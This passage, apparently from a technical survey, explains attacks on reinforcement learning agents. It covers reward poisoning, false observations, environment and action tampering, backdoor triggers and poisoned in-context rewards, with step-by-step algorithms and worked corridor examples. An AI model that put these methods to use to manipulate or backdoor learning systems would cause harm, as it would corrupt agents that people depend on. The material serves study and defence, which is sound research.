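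The attacker solves an optimization problem that minimizes the total change to the rewards while ensuring that, in every state, the target action's Q-value exceeds every other action's by a chosen margin. The problem is convex, so any solution that small adjustments can't improve is also the best overall, and standard software can find it.

Ma and colleagues' smallest example has two states. Staying in a state gives a reward of 1, moving to the other gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the agent should always stay. An attacker who wants the agent always to move, with a margin of 1 between the two actions' Q-values, does best by swapping the recorded rewards to 0 for staying and 1 for moving.

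An attacker can make this kind of learner adopt any policy, provided the data contain every action in every state at least once. If the attacker keeps the largest change to any single reward as small as possible, that change will be between (1 − γ)/2 and (1 + γ)/2 times the gap to be reversed, including the margin.

Other learners limit which policies an attacker can teach. Ma and colleagues also attacked a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller whose action is always a linear function of the state. False rewards cannot teach it a nonlinear policy, or even every linear one. The attacker has to choose a target policy that the controller could learn from some set of rewards.

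### Waiting for the agent or leading it

An attacker with access to stored data can edit the reward for any recorded action, but one who poisons an agent as it acts can falsify an action's reward only when the agent takes that action. The second attacker therefore can't teach the agent what to do in a target state it never visits.

The attack that Zhang and colleagues use to establish Δ₃ does not steer the agent toward the target states. It is non-adaptive: δₜ depends only on the state, the action and the next state, not on what the agent has learned so far. On the chain, the agent soon learns to move right in most states, as the target policy requires. This keeps it away from the leftmost state, where it still has to learn to walk into the wall. The agent in the experiments acts at random 10% of the time, so once it prefers to move right, it moves left on only 5% of steps. Under Zhang and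 colleagues' formula, the expected time to reach the leftmost state then grows about 19-fold with each state added to the chain. The time a non-adaptive attack needs can therefore grow exponentially with the number of states.

An adaptive attack also takes account of the agent's current Q-table. Zhang and colleagues' Fast Adaptive Attack uses this information to lead the agent to each target state in turn:

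1. The attacker ranks the target states by their distance from the start, with the farthest first.
2. For the first target state on the list where the agent hasn't yet learned the target action, the attacker works out the shortest route there.
3. Whenever the agent takes an action that the attacker wants, either on the route or in the target state, the attacker adds just enough reward to make its Q-value the highest in that state. If the agent takes an unwanted action, the attacker subtracts enough to push its value below that of a wanted one.
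4. Once the agent has learned the target action, the attacker moves on to the next target state without disturbing the ones already taught.

The order matters because if the attacker first taught the agent to move right in the second state from the left, the agent could no longer reach the leftmost state.

In grid-like environments with few target states, the number of steps the Fast Adaptive Attack needs grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the attack needs larger false rewards. On the five-state chain, it took about 30 steps to impose the target policy, while the agent under the non-adaptive attack departed from that policy on about 9,430 of 100,000 steps. However, the adaptive attacker had a Δ of 1, equal to the genuine reward for reaching the goal, and the non-adaptive attacker had a Δ of 0.2.

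In a fairer comparison, every attacker had a Δ of 2, on chains of 3 to 12 states. The attack cost still grew roughly exponentially with chain length for the best non-adaptive attack, but linearly for the adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks lose this advantage when the false rewards have to be small. With a Δ of 0.1 on the five-state chain, they did no better than non-adaptive ones.

Zhang and colleagues also trained attackers with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm. On longer chains and a 10-by-10 grid, attackers trained with TD3 alone never got the agent to learn all the target actions, perhaps because they seldom found the more remote target states. They did better when they started from the Fast Adaptive Attack and learned to improve on it. This combination needed 13 steps on the five-state chain with a Δ of 1. For one target policy on the grid, it needed about 500 steps, compared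 with 1,000 for the Fast Adaptive Attack alone.

False rewards can also ruin a good policy that an agent has already learned, if the agent is still updating it. In another experiment, a DQN agent had learned to balance a pole on a moving cart for the full 200 steps of an episode. It kept training while an attacker falsified its rewards, and its performance collapsed. The collapse was much faster with a TD3 attacker than with one that subtracted 1.1 from every reward.

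### A false environment for an unknown learner

Most attackers can't read the agent's Q-table and may not know which algorithm it uses. Xu, Zeng and Singh designed attacks for this situation in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker sees the current state, action and reward at each step, but doesn't know how the environment works and can't store past steps. It wants even the best policy the agent finds during training to perform badly, which is a looser aim than that of Zhang and colleagues' attacker.

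Xu and colleagues call their method an adversarial MDP attack, after the Markov decision process. The attacker invents a false reward function, R̂, and applies it consistently:

δₜ = R̂(sₜ, aₜ) − rₜ

The agent then effectively trains in a stable environment with the true states and transitions but different rewards. A competent learning algorithm will find a nearly optimal policy for that environment and will mostly take nearly optimal actions during training. The attack relies on this competence, so the attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the agent uses.

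For a false reward function R̂ to be efficient, policies that do well under it must do badly under the true rewards. R̂ must also match the true rewards for the actions those policies take, so that the attacker has less to change as the agent learns. Reversing the sign of every reward meets only the first condition, because the attacker has to change the reward at every step. When Xu and colleagues let this attack alter 1% of rewards, it did little or no harm to agents learning to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

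Their own attacks start from an arbitrary policy, which the attacker can generate at random:

- **Action evasion (AE)** penalizes the agent whenever its action is close to the one this policy would take, so the agent learns to avoid those actions. In a maze with a single correct turning at each junction, the attacker only has to rule out one of those turnings to stop the agent reaching the exit.
- **Action inducing (AI)** penalizes the agent whenever its action is far from the one this policy would take, so the agent learns to imitate the random policy. This suits a maze without walls, where an agent that avoids one direction in each place can still find another way out.

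The next table shows results for Hopper agents trained for 600,000 steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for controlling robots. Each score is for the best policy the agent found, averaged over ten runs. The average score without an attack was 3,496.

| Attack | 0.1% of steps | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| Action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
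| Action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |

Falsifying 2% of rewards (12,000 steps) through action evasion left the agent with almost no reward, while randomly corrupting the same share had no visible effect. Random corruption adds the same amount, on average, to the rewards for good and bad actions. Xu and colleagues prove that this can't mislead a competent learner if, for instance, every policy produces episodes of the same length.

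Action evasion starts to work abruptly as the share of poisoned steps rises from 0.5% to 2%. One likely reason is that the attacker in these experiments had to stop when its budget ran out. If the agent was still trying the penalized actions at that point, true rewards could correct its estimates. The threshold also depends on the learning algorithm. Against TD3 agents, action evasion cut the Hopper score to 159 by poisoning only 1% of steps.

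The false rewards were few but very large. In Hopper, the attacker could change a reward by 25, whereas the average reward per step ranges only from 0 for the worst policy to 4 for the best. A second limit capped the total change per episode, which allowed at most 100 changes of that size in an episode of up to 1,000 steps. Anyone who looked at the individual rewards could easily have spotted the false ones.

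The attacks did not always work. For example, they failed against one DQN variant in the spacecraft-landing game LunarLander, possibly because the algorithm learned less efficiently than the theory assumes. They also cannot make the agent learn a policy the attacker chooses. An attacker who already has a good policy for the task can strengthen action evasion by penalizing that policy's actions instead of random ones, but a black-box attacker doesn't have that knowledge.

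### Environments that resist cheap poisoning

Zhang and colleagues' thresholds leave a wide range of cases undecided, and Xu and colleagues' experiments can't show that an attack is impossible. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact dividing line between cases where an attack is possible and cases where it isn't, for a class of environments called linear MDPs.

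In a linear MDP, each action in each state has a list of d numbers, φ(s, a), called its features. The reward is the weighted sum φ(s, a)·θ, where θ is a list of d weights, and the transition probabilities depend on the features in a similar way. The weights may differ between steps of an episode. Because many actions share weights, an agent can use its experience of some actions to predict the reward for another it has rarely tried.

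Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues consider an agent that trains for T episodes. They call an environment attackable if an attacker can make the agent follow a target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes while keeping the total change to the rewards sublinear. This means that the total grows more slowly than T, so the average change per episode shrinks towards zero. A total equal to the square root of T, for example, averages 0.1 per episode after 100 episodes and 0.01 after 10,000. The attack must work against any "no-regret" learner, one whose average shortfall from the best policy also shrinks towards zero.

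To test for this, the attacker looks for false weights θ† that make the gap ε as large as possible under three constraints:

- **The target action wins.** In every state that the target policy visits, the Q-value of the target action under the false rewards exceeds that of every other action by at least ε.
- **The target action's reward stays true.** In those same states, φ·θ† equals φ·θ for the target action. The attacker then pays nothing when the agent does as the attacker wishes.
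- **The false weights stay within bounds.** The length of θ†, in the geometric sense, is at most √d, the same limit that applies to the true weights.

This is another convex problem, so a solver can find the largest possible gap, ε*. The environment is attackable if ε* is positive. The attacker then reports the false rewards only when the agent departs from the target policy. Each departure appears to lower the agent's return by at least ε*, so a no-regret learner departs less and less often, and the attacker has fewer rewards to change over time.

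Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call an environment intrinsically robust if ε* is zero or negative. For example, suppose a task has one state, one step and two actions. The target action has features (0.5, 0) and a reward of 0.2, while the other action has features (1, 0) and a reward of 0.4. The first weight must be 0.4 to give the target action its true reward, which also gives the other action a reward of 0.4. No choice of θ† changes this, so ε* is −0.2. An attacker could still report 0 whenever the agent tries the better action. But an agent that mostly takes the target action, and sees its true reward, will keep estimating the first weight at about 0.4 and predicting twice the reward for the other action. To overcome this, the attacker would have to falsify rewards in a number of episodes proportional to T.

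"Robust" is a weaker claim here than it sounds. The proof shows that sublinear attacks fail against LSVI-UCB, an ordinary learning algorithm with no special defences, but not that they fail against every learner. An attacker with a large enough budget may also succeed in a robust environment.

A table of states and actions is a special case of a linear MDP in which every action in every state has a feature of its own. The attacker can then alter each reward separately. For this case, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues replace the limit on θ† with Zhang and colleagues' limit on the size of each false reward and give ε* as

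ε* = 2(Δ − Δ₃) / (1 + γ)

This is the gap that Zhang and colleagues' construction achieves. It makes more sense as a gap the attacker is guaranteed than as the largest one possible, because it is negative when Δ is 0.1 on the five-state chain, where attacks still succeeded.

Few interesting tasks are linear MDPs, so the experiments used approximations. A neural network method called CTRL learned features that made each task nearly linear. CTRL learns different features on every run, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues repeated it until they had 100 versions of each task that their test classed as attackable and 100 that it classed as robust. They attacked an agent in each version for up to 20,000 episodes, with full knowledge of the learned features. In Half-Cheetah, for instance, the attacker tried to make a two-legged running robot run backwards.

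The table shows how often the outcome matched the prediction. "Cost" records whether the attacker's running total fell below a straight line fitted to the start of training, as predicted for an attackable environment. "Behaviour" records whether the agent ended up doing what the attacker wanted.

| Task | Attackable: cost | Attackable: behaviour | Robust: cost | Robust: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
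| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The match is close, but the prediction applies to the learned version of a task, not the task itself. The same robot can test as attackable on one run of CTRL and robust on the next, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to the original environment. A designer therefore can't use the test to show that Half-Cheetah is safe.

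The measures of success are also crude. In FrozenLake, where the agent must cross a frozen lake to reach a gift, the attack counts as successful if the agent doesn't reach the gift, but an agent that had learned nothing useful could fail in the same way. In MountainCar, the attacker wants the car to climb the left hill instead of the right one, and the attack counts as successful even if the car's average position is only slightly left of the start.

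Errors in the features affect the verdict most. In a separate test on artificial linear MDPs, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues added random noise to the inputs to the calculation. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the verdict. Noise in the reward weights hardly affected clear cases, where ε* was above 0.1 or below −0.1, but at the highest noise level only 60% of borderline verdicts stayed the same. Even slight noise in the features often reversed the verdict, and the features in the robot experiments were estimates.

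An attacker who doesn't know the features' weights or the transitions must also estimate them. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a two-stage attack that first steers the agent towards the target policy while collecting data, then uses the data to design a fixed set of penalties for other actions. Under extra assumptions, including a particular type of learner, the total attack cost grows roughly as T^(3/4), which is still sublinear. If the calculation fails at either stage, this shows only that this attack can't guarantee success with the available data. Another attack might still work.

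## What happens when one small task is attacked in both ways?

Either attack can trap a robot in a corridor of five cells, a task small enough to work out by hand. The cells are numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and the goal is in cell 3. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of −0.1, including a move into the wall at either end, which leaves the robot where it was. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The task adapts the five-state chain that Zhang and colleagues used by moving the goal to the middle.

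### The corridor without an attacker

Moving right from cell 2 enters the goal, so it is worth 1. Moving right from cell 1 costs 0.1 and leads to cell 2, so it is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. Moving left from cell 2 leads to cell 1, where the best action is worth 0.8, so it is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62. Moving left from cell 1 hits the wall and leaves the robot in cell 1, which also comes to 0.62. The other half of the corridor is a mirror image:

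| Cell | Value of left | Value of right | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.80 | Right |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.00 | Right |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.62 | Left |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.62 | Left |

Cell 3 has no row because the episode is over once the robot gets there.

### A false position

Suppose the robot has learned these values and its policy is now frozen. An attacker may misreport the robot's position by up to two cells. The reported cell must be one where the robot would have to act, so it cannot be cell 3.

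When the robot is in cell 2, the attacker reports cell 4. The robot moves left, as it should in cell 4, and arrives in cell 1. The attacker reports cell 1 truthfully, and the robot moves right, back to cell 2. This repeats forever at a cost of 0.1 per move, so the return from cell 2 is

−0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081 − … = −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1

Without the attack, the return would have been 1. With it, the return is as low as any attack could make it, because no move in the corridor subtracts more than 0.1 from the return. The attacker achieves this by lying on every second step.

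An attacker who could misreport the position by only one cell would do no damage, because cell 2 could be reported only as cell 1, where the robot also moves right. A budget of two cells allows the maximum damage, because the reported position can then be on the other side of the goal, where the best action is to move left.

### False rewards

A second robot always observes its true position but is still learning, using Q-learning. The attacker wants it to learn to move left in cell 2, and must reverse a gap of 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 to do so. Under Zhang and colleagues' formulas, the attack must fail if the limit on the change to each reward is below 0.05 × 0.38 = 0.019, and can always succeed if the limit is above 0.95 × 0.38 = 0.361.

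Their construction raises the value of left in cell 2 and lowers the value of right by the same amount, which has to be more than half the gap, or 0.19. With a shift of 0.2, the attacker needs these rewards:

| Move | True reward | False reward | Change | Value learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 2 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.80 |
| Left from cell 2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | +0.2 | 0.82 |
| Right from cell 1 | −0.1 | 0.062 | +0.162 | 0.80 |
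| Left from cell 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.62 |

The third change offsets a drop in the value of cell 2. The best action there is now worth 0.82 instead of 1, which would lower the value of moving there from cell 1 by 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.162, so the attacker adds that amount back.

The second robot learns to move left in cell 2 and right in cell 1, so it goes back and forth exactly as the first one does. Its own table gives the loop a value of 0.82, but the loop's true return is −1.

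The changes are much smaller than 0.361 because that threshold is for a worst case that doesn't arise here. In that case, the attacker has to raise the value of a move by 0.19 when the move leads to a state whose best value has fallen by 0.19. The change in reward must make up for both, which takes 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.361. No move in the corridor combines the two. Moving left from cell 2 leads to cell 1, where the attacker doesn't change the values.

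The corridor is also simple enough to calculate an exact limit. Moving right from cell 2 ends the episode, so the attacker can falsify only that one reward and can't keep the value of the move below 1 − Δ, where Δ is the largest change allowed. A robot that keeps turning back receives at most −0.1 + Δ per move, which adds up to −1 + 10Δ. Turning back looks better only if Δ exceeds 2/11, or about 0.182. This limit also applies to adaptive attackers, provided the robot keeps trying both actions. The construction is therefore close to the best possible attack, while the failure threshold of 0.019 understates the change the robot can withstand almost tenfold.

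Other restrictions on the attacker affect how large its changes must be. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) gives conditions under which an attacker can teach any policy by falsifying the signal in only some of the states. An attacker confined to cell 2 can still trap the robot, but it cannot raise the reward for leaving cell 1. Each lap of two moves then yields at most −0.1 + Δ − 0.09 = Δ − 0.19, and endless laps yield at most (Δ − 0.19)/0.19. This exceeds 1 − Δ only if the attacker can make changes of more than 0.319.

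If the attacker can reach only a small share of the rewards, each change has to be larger. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) proves that when an attacker falsifies rewards at random with a fixed probability, Q-learning converges to the correct values for a task whose rewards are the averages of the true and false ones. In the corridor, an attacker who reaches 1% of rewards would need changes of 20 instead of 0.2. The paper's own example has five states and a first move that pays d to the left and −d to the right, with equal expected rewards afterwards. If d is 1 and the attacker reaches 1% of rewards, false rewards of −199 for left and 199 for right swap the two averages and so change the best action. Limiting the share of falsified rewards therefore does not protect ordinary Q-learning unless their size is also limited.

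### When the attackers leave

Anyone who watched only the robots' movements, or the rewards that the corridor really pays, could not tell the two cases apart. The difference lies in what each robot has learned:

| In cell 2 | Robot with false positions | Robot with false rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Position reported | 4 | 2 |
| Learned value of left | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Learned value of right | 1.00 | 0.80 |
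| Move during the attack | Left | Left |
| True return during the attack | −1 | −1 |
| Move after the attacker leaves | Right | Left |

Once the first attacker leaves, the first robot chooses the correct action at its next step. It reaches the goal in one move from cell 2 and in two moves from cell 1.

If the second robot's policy is frozen when the second attacker leaves, the robot keeps going back and forth indefinitely. If it continues learning from true rewards, how soon it recovers depends on how the attacker poisoned it. The attack in the table left the values of the two actions only 0.02 apart. With the learning rate of 0.9 that Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments, a single true reward for moving left lowers the value of that move from 0.82 to 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.62 = 0.64, which makes moving right the higher-valued action again.

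Another attack on the same robot lasts longer. The attacker reports −1.1 instead of 1 whenever the robot enters the goal from cell 2, and changes no other reward. The change is 2.1, but it is made only when the robot doesn't do what the attacker wants, as in the attack of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues. The robot learns that moving right is worth −1.1 and turning back is worth −1.

After this attacker leaves, the true rewards are consistent with what the robot has learned about turning back, because a robot that turns back forever does earn −1. The false value is the one for moving right, which the robot now avoids. If it makes 10% of its moves at random, it tries right on 5% of its visits to cell 2, so it needs about 20 visits on average to try it once. One true reward then raises the value of right from −1.1 to 0.79, and the robot recovers. A robot that never tries right will never recover,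 even though it is still learning from genuine rewards.

Retraining from scratch on clean data avoids this problem but can take a lot of computation, and the evidence on faster alternatives is mixed. *TrajDeleter* (2024) makes an agent trained on stored data "unlearn" selected records. Poisoning 5% of the data had lowered average returns by 7% to 37% across three tasks, and unlearning brought the agents back to the level of agents retrained on clean data. However, the attack changed the recorded actions, not the rewards, and the method requires knowing which records to remove. Outside reinforcement learning, *Position* (2026), a paper on language models, cites tests in which unlearning methods often failed to remove behaviour caused by poisoned data, even when given exactly the poisoned samples.

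*Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* instead prepares agents to recover from poisoning. Many agents contribute to a shared model of how their environments work. A poisoned agent adapts this model to its own environment and uses it to correct its policy. In a grid world, poisoned agents recovered within two episodes. But the attacker had altered the environment's dynamics during training, so the result may not carry over to false rewards.

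### Moving the goal

Now move the goal from cell 3 to cell 5 and train a new robot without interference. The best action is right in every cell, worth 0.458, 0.62, 0.8 and 1 in cells 1 to 4. (This is Zhang and colleagues' chain in all but one detail. Their published thresholds fit a final move that also costs 0.1, so that reaching the goal pays 0.9 on balance.)

An attacker who misreports this robot's position can't do any harm, because the robot moves right whichever of the four cells the attacker reports. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove more generally that an agent's loss from false observations is at most a constant times the largest difference those observations can make to its action probabilities. Here that difference is zero. The bound is much less informative when the difference isn't zero. In the first corridor, the constant is 182, while the true loss was 2.

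The same robot is still vulnerable to reward poisoning if it keeps learning. Moving left from cell 2 is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.458 = 0.312, so the attacker must reverse a gap of 0.308. Zhang and colleagues' construction needs changes of just over half that, about 0.154, which is less than in the first corridor. The robot then moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 as before, and its return from cell 2 falls from 0.62 to −1.

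The reverse is also possible. In the first corridor, an attacker who can change each reward by only 0.1, which is below the exact limit of 0.182, can't teach the robot to turn back in cell 2. But an attacker who misreports the robot's position by two cells traps it immediately. The two vulnerabilities are therefore independent, so testing an agent against one attack doesn't establish whether it is safe from the other.

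An agent can also suffer both attacks. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) includes experiments in which agents learned from data with corrupted rewards and then acted on perturbed observations. The corruption in the training data was random, whereas an attacker could choose false rewards that make the policy vulnerable to false observations. In the second corridor, the clean policy doesn't depend on the robot's position, but the poisoned one moves left in cell 2 and right everywhere else. An attacker can then report cell 2 whenever the robot is in cell 4, and the robot will turn back one step short of the goal.

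## Which attacks fit neither description?

State perturbation and reward poisoning account for two of the eight combinations of signal and stage. McMahan and colleagues' grid illustrated two more, in which an attacker moves a trained agent or overrides its actions. Three others occur during training, when an attacker can falsify observations, alter the environment or replace actions. The eighth, giving false rewards to an agent with a frozen policy, is usually harmless. A backdoor doesn't fit the table because it needs both stages, and neither does a misleading companion, which falsifies no signal.

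### False observations during training

In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) attacked a DQN agent while it was learning to play Pong. The attacker could alter the screen pixels but not the score, so the agent's rewards were genuine. Yet the attacker aimed to make the agent learn a target policy, as reward poisoners often do.

The attack works through the way a DQN learns. The algorithm keeps two copies of the network. It updates the first, Q, continually, and refreshes the second, Q̂, from the first only at intervals, which keeps learning stable. After each step it calculates a target for the value of the action the agent has just taken, and moves Q(sₜ, aₜ) towards it:

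y = rₜ + γ maxₐ Q̂(sₜ₊₁, a)

This is the bracketed estimate from Q-learning, with a network in place of the table. A reward poisoner changes the first term, rₜ. An attacker who alters the image of the next state changes the second term, because Q̂ then estimates the action values from a false image.

In the corridor with the goal in cell 3, suppose the robot has learned the correct values, is still updating them, and moves right from cell 1 to cell 2. The target should be −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. If an attacker reports that the robot is still in cell 1, where the best action is worth 0.8, the target becomes −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62. Subtracting 0.18 from the reward would have had the same effect on this update.

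An agent that sees a false image also bases its next action on it, and the algorithm stores the result as experience of that image. A DQN learns from random samples of its stored experience, so it can keep learning from a false image long after the attacker produced it.

Behzadan and Munir's attacker prepares by training its own DQN on a reward function of its choice, which gives it the target policy. It can't see the victim's weights, so it also sets up a replica of the victim's network with random weights. During the victim's training, it repeats four steps:

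1. It observes the victim's state, action and reward, and the state that comes next.
2. It looks up the action that the target policy would take in that next state.
3. It uses the replica to find a small change to the image that makes this action the highest-rated one.
4. It trains the replica on the altered experience and passes the altered image to the victim.

The replica is useful only if images that mislead it also mislead the victim. To test this, Behzadan and Munir trained two similar networks on the same stored experience. More than 70% of the perturbations they computed for one network also affected the other.

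In the main experiment, the agent saw four successive 80-by-80 images and could move its paddle up, move it down or leave it still. Without an attack, it needed about 1.5 million training steps to win 51% of the time against a simple computer opponent. The attacker's reward was the negative of the game score, so its target policy was one that loses. The attacked agent's score soon fell below that of an unattacked agent, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

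Behzadan and Munir measured the agent's score while the attacker was still altering its images, so the agent may have lost partly because those images misled it at the time. The low score also doesn't show that the agent had learned the attacker's particular policy, because an agent can lose at Pong in many ways.

Their follow-up, *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, helps with the first of these. In Pong and Breakout, Behzadan and Munir altered each training image with a fixed probability, starting when the agents had nearly mastered the game, and then tested the agents on clean images. Agents trained with 80% or 100% of their images altered still played badly on clean ones, so the attack had damaged the policy. At 20% and 40%, the agents got worse for a while, recovered, and eventually played almost as well on clean images as agents that had never been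 attacked. They were also harder to mislead at test time, an effect that adversarial training exploits. The attacker knew the victim's weights and wanted only to provoke wrong actions, so the follow-up doesn't show whether an attacker can teach a chosen policy this way.

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, tested the replica attack on three Atari games, changing each pixel by at most 1/255. They found that adding random noise to the learner's weights during training made the attack less harmful.

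### False states in stored data

An attacker who can edit stored data doesn't have to intercept anything in transit. In *ADG*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) corrupted the recorded states in data sets for simulated robots. They used both random noise and noise chosen by following a gradient to states that a trained value function rated as poor. When they deleted the corrupted records and trained agents on the remaining clean data, the agents still did not fully regain their performance, especially when the data set was small. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the gaps left by the deletions, which break up the sequences that the agents learn from.

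Corrupted states are also harder to repair than corrupted rewards, because a reward is one number and a state may contain many. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that corrupted observations cause large drops in performance even for RIQL, a method designed to withstand corrupted data.

Whether an attack happens during training or at test time matters as much as which signal it corrupts. DMBP, one of the defences that Sun and colleagues attacked with SHIFT, removes noise from observations at test time. Liu and colleagues point out that DMBP needs clean training data, so it doesn't help when someone has corrupted the states in that data.

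False observations are also hard to distinguish from a false environment in stored data. A live robot moves from its true position even if its camera shows a different one, but a data set contains only what was recorded. If someone changes a recorded next state, the change could represent either a false sensor reading or a different result of the action, and the data can't show which. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) calls noise in the recorded next states a "dynamics attack", although the environment never changed.

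### A different environment

In environment poisoning, the attacker actually changes what the agent's actions lead to. For example, the attacker might alter a corridor so that moving right from cell 2 takes the robot back to cell 1. The robot would observe its position correctly and receive the correct reward for each move, but it would learn a transition that exists only during the attack.

Rakhsha and colleagues argue that changing the transitions is sometimes a more natural attack than changing the rewards. In inventory management, for example, supply and demand determine how stock levels change, and an attacker may find it easier to influence the market than to falsify the profits. One of their attacks finds the state with the lowest value under the target policy. It then makes every action that departs from the policy more likely to lead to that state, without changing the effects of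 the actions the policy chooses. The learner comes to prefer the target policy because the alternatives now lead to worse outcomes.

An attacker who changes only the transitions can't always succeed. If every state gives about the same reward, sending the agent to a different one makes little difference to its total reward. Rakhsha and colleagues give an example with four states, two of which give a reward of 0.5 while another gives −0.5. The agent can go left or right, and the attacker wants it always to go right. The attacker could make this the best policy by any margin if it changed the rewards, but by no more than about 0.85 per step if it changed only the transitions.

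### Replaced actions

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π∗s*, note that an attacker who controls an agent's actuators during training also corrupts its experience. The agent stores the action it chose together with the consequences of a different one.

Suppose an attacker swaps left and right throughout the robot's training in the first corridor. The robot learns to choose left in cells 1 and 2 and right in cells 4 and 5. While the attack continues, these choices are correct, and the robot reaches the goal as quickly as it would without an attacker. If the policy is frozen when the attacker leaves, the robot walks to the nearest end of the corridor and pushes against the wall forever, for a return of −1. The harm begins when the attack ends, unlike in a state-perturbation attack, which does its harm while the attacker is present.

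An attacker can also corrupt the reward and the observations at once. Behzadan and Munir describe a vehicle whose reward depends on its GPS-measured distance from a destination. Spoofing the GPS signal falsifies that reward. If the vehicle also navigates by GPS, the spoofing corrupts its observations too, and false observations will still mislead it after training ends.

### Backdoors and misleading companions

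A backdoor attack begins during training, when the attacker plants a behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. At test time, the agent acts normally until it observes the trigger, so testing whether it behaves well once the attacker has left would miss the backdoor. Presenting the trigger resembles a state-perturbation attack, but the trigger would have no special effect on a policy without the backdoor. The trigger also needn't be a false observation. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther et al., 2023) cites research in which an opponent's own moves set off the hidden behaviour.

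Mohammadi and colleagues mainly study an attack that falsifies nothing. The victim learns alongside another agent, its peer, whose behavior the attacker controls during training. In their simplest example, the peer plays A or B, and the victim can play A, play B or pass. The victim earns 1 for matching the peer, 0 for a mismatch, and a fixed amount r, between 0 and 1, for passing. The peer normally plays A, so the victim should learn to play A.

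The attacker wants the victim to learn to pass. If the peer chooses between A and B with equal probability, either guess earns the victim 0.5 on average, so passing is better whenever r is above 0.5. With an r of 0.6, the victim learns to pass. If its policy is then frozen and the peer goes back to playing A, the victim keeps earning 0.6 per round when it could earn 1. With an r of 0.4, the attack is impossible, because either A or B earns at least 0.5 on average whatever the peer does. A reward poisoner could still succeed in that case by reporting a reward above 1 for passing.

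For larger tasks, Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can answer the question efficiently in every case. They still found working attacks in several simulations, including one in which the attacker controlled customer demand while the victim learned how much stock to buy. Attacks were harder when the attacker only partly controlled the peer, or when the victim learned the best response less precisely.

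This attack is closest to environment poisoning because the peer is part of the victim's environment. In its test-time counterpart, an opponent learns to exploit a victim that has stopped learning.

### When a false reward reaches a frozen policy

An ordinary frozen policy chooses its actions from observations alone, and false rewards don't change those observations or the next state. False rewards of any size therefore can't change what the agent does, though they can deceive anyone who reads the scores.

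The argument assumes that no learning algorithm is still updating the policy and that the policy doesn't take rewards as an input. The first assumption fails for an agent that keeps learning after release. Majadas, García and Fernández (2021), in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, studied agents that had already learned to reach a goal in a 20-by-20 grid and were still updating. From episode 1,000 on, the attacker reversed the sign of the reward for reaching a goal, with a fixed probability each time. A probability of 0.3 was enough to ruin the policy of an agent that never explored by trying random actions. Some agents that explored a little partly recovered. Above 0.4, all the learned policies failed.

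With 40% of the rewards reversed, reaching a goal still earns a positive reward on average, so the average reward doesn't explain the collapse. Majadas and colleagues attribute it mainly to consecutive false rewards. At their learning rate of 0.125, six false rewards of −1 in a row are enough to pull a value of 1 below zero. The agent then avoids the goal and seldom receives the true rewards that would correct the value. This also explains why the attacker needed the fewest false rewards in total when it falsified every reward.

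The second assumption fails for some agents whose weights are fixed. The Decision Transformer, one of the methods tested in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, takes the return it is still supposed to earn as an input. In normal use, the software starts with a desired return and subtracts each reward as it arrives, so a false reward changes the input to the next decision.

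### Agents that learn from their context

Other agents take their recent history as input, including rewards. This history is called the context. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on many tasks to predict the best action from the current state and a record of earlier states, actions and rewards. On a new task, the weights of this Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) stay the same, but its choices improve as the record grows. In effect, it runs a learning algorithm each time it processes its context.

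Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, poisoned the rewards in that record. In their first test, the agent chose 500 times among five options, each of which gave a random reward around its own fixed average. The attacker learned how much to add to or subtract from each option's reward, and its changes reached the agent on 40% of steps. The table gives the agent's regret, the total amount by which its choices fell short of the best option. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167. Thompson sampling and UCB are standard learning algorithms for this kind of task. Each agent in the last column faced an attacker trained against it.

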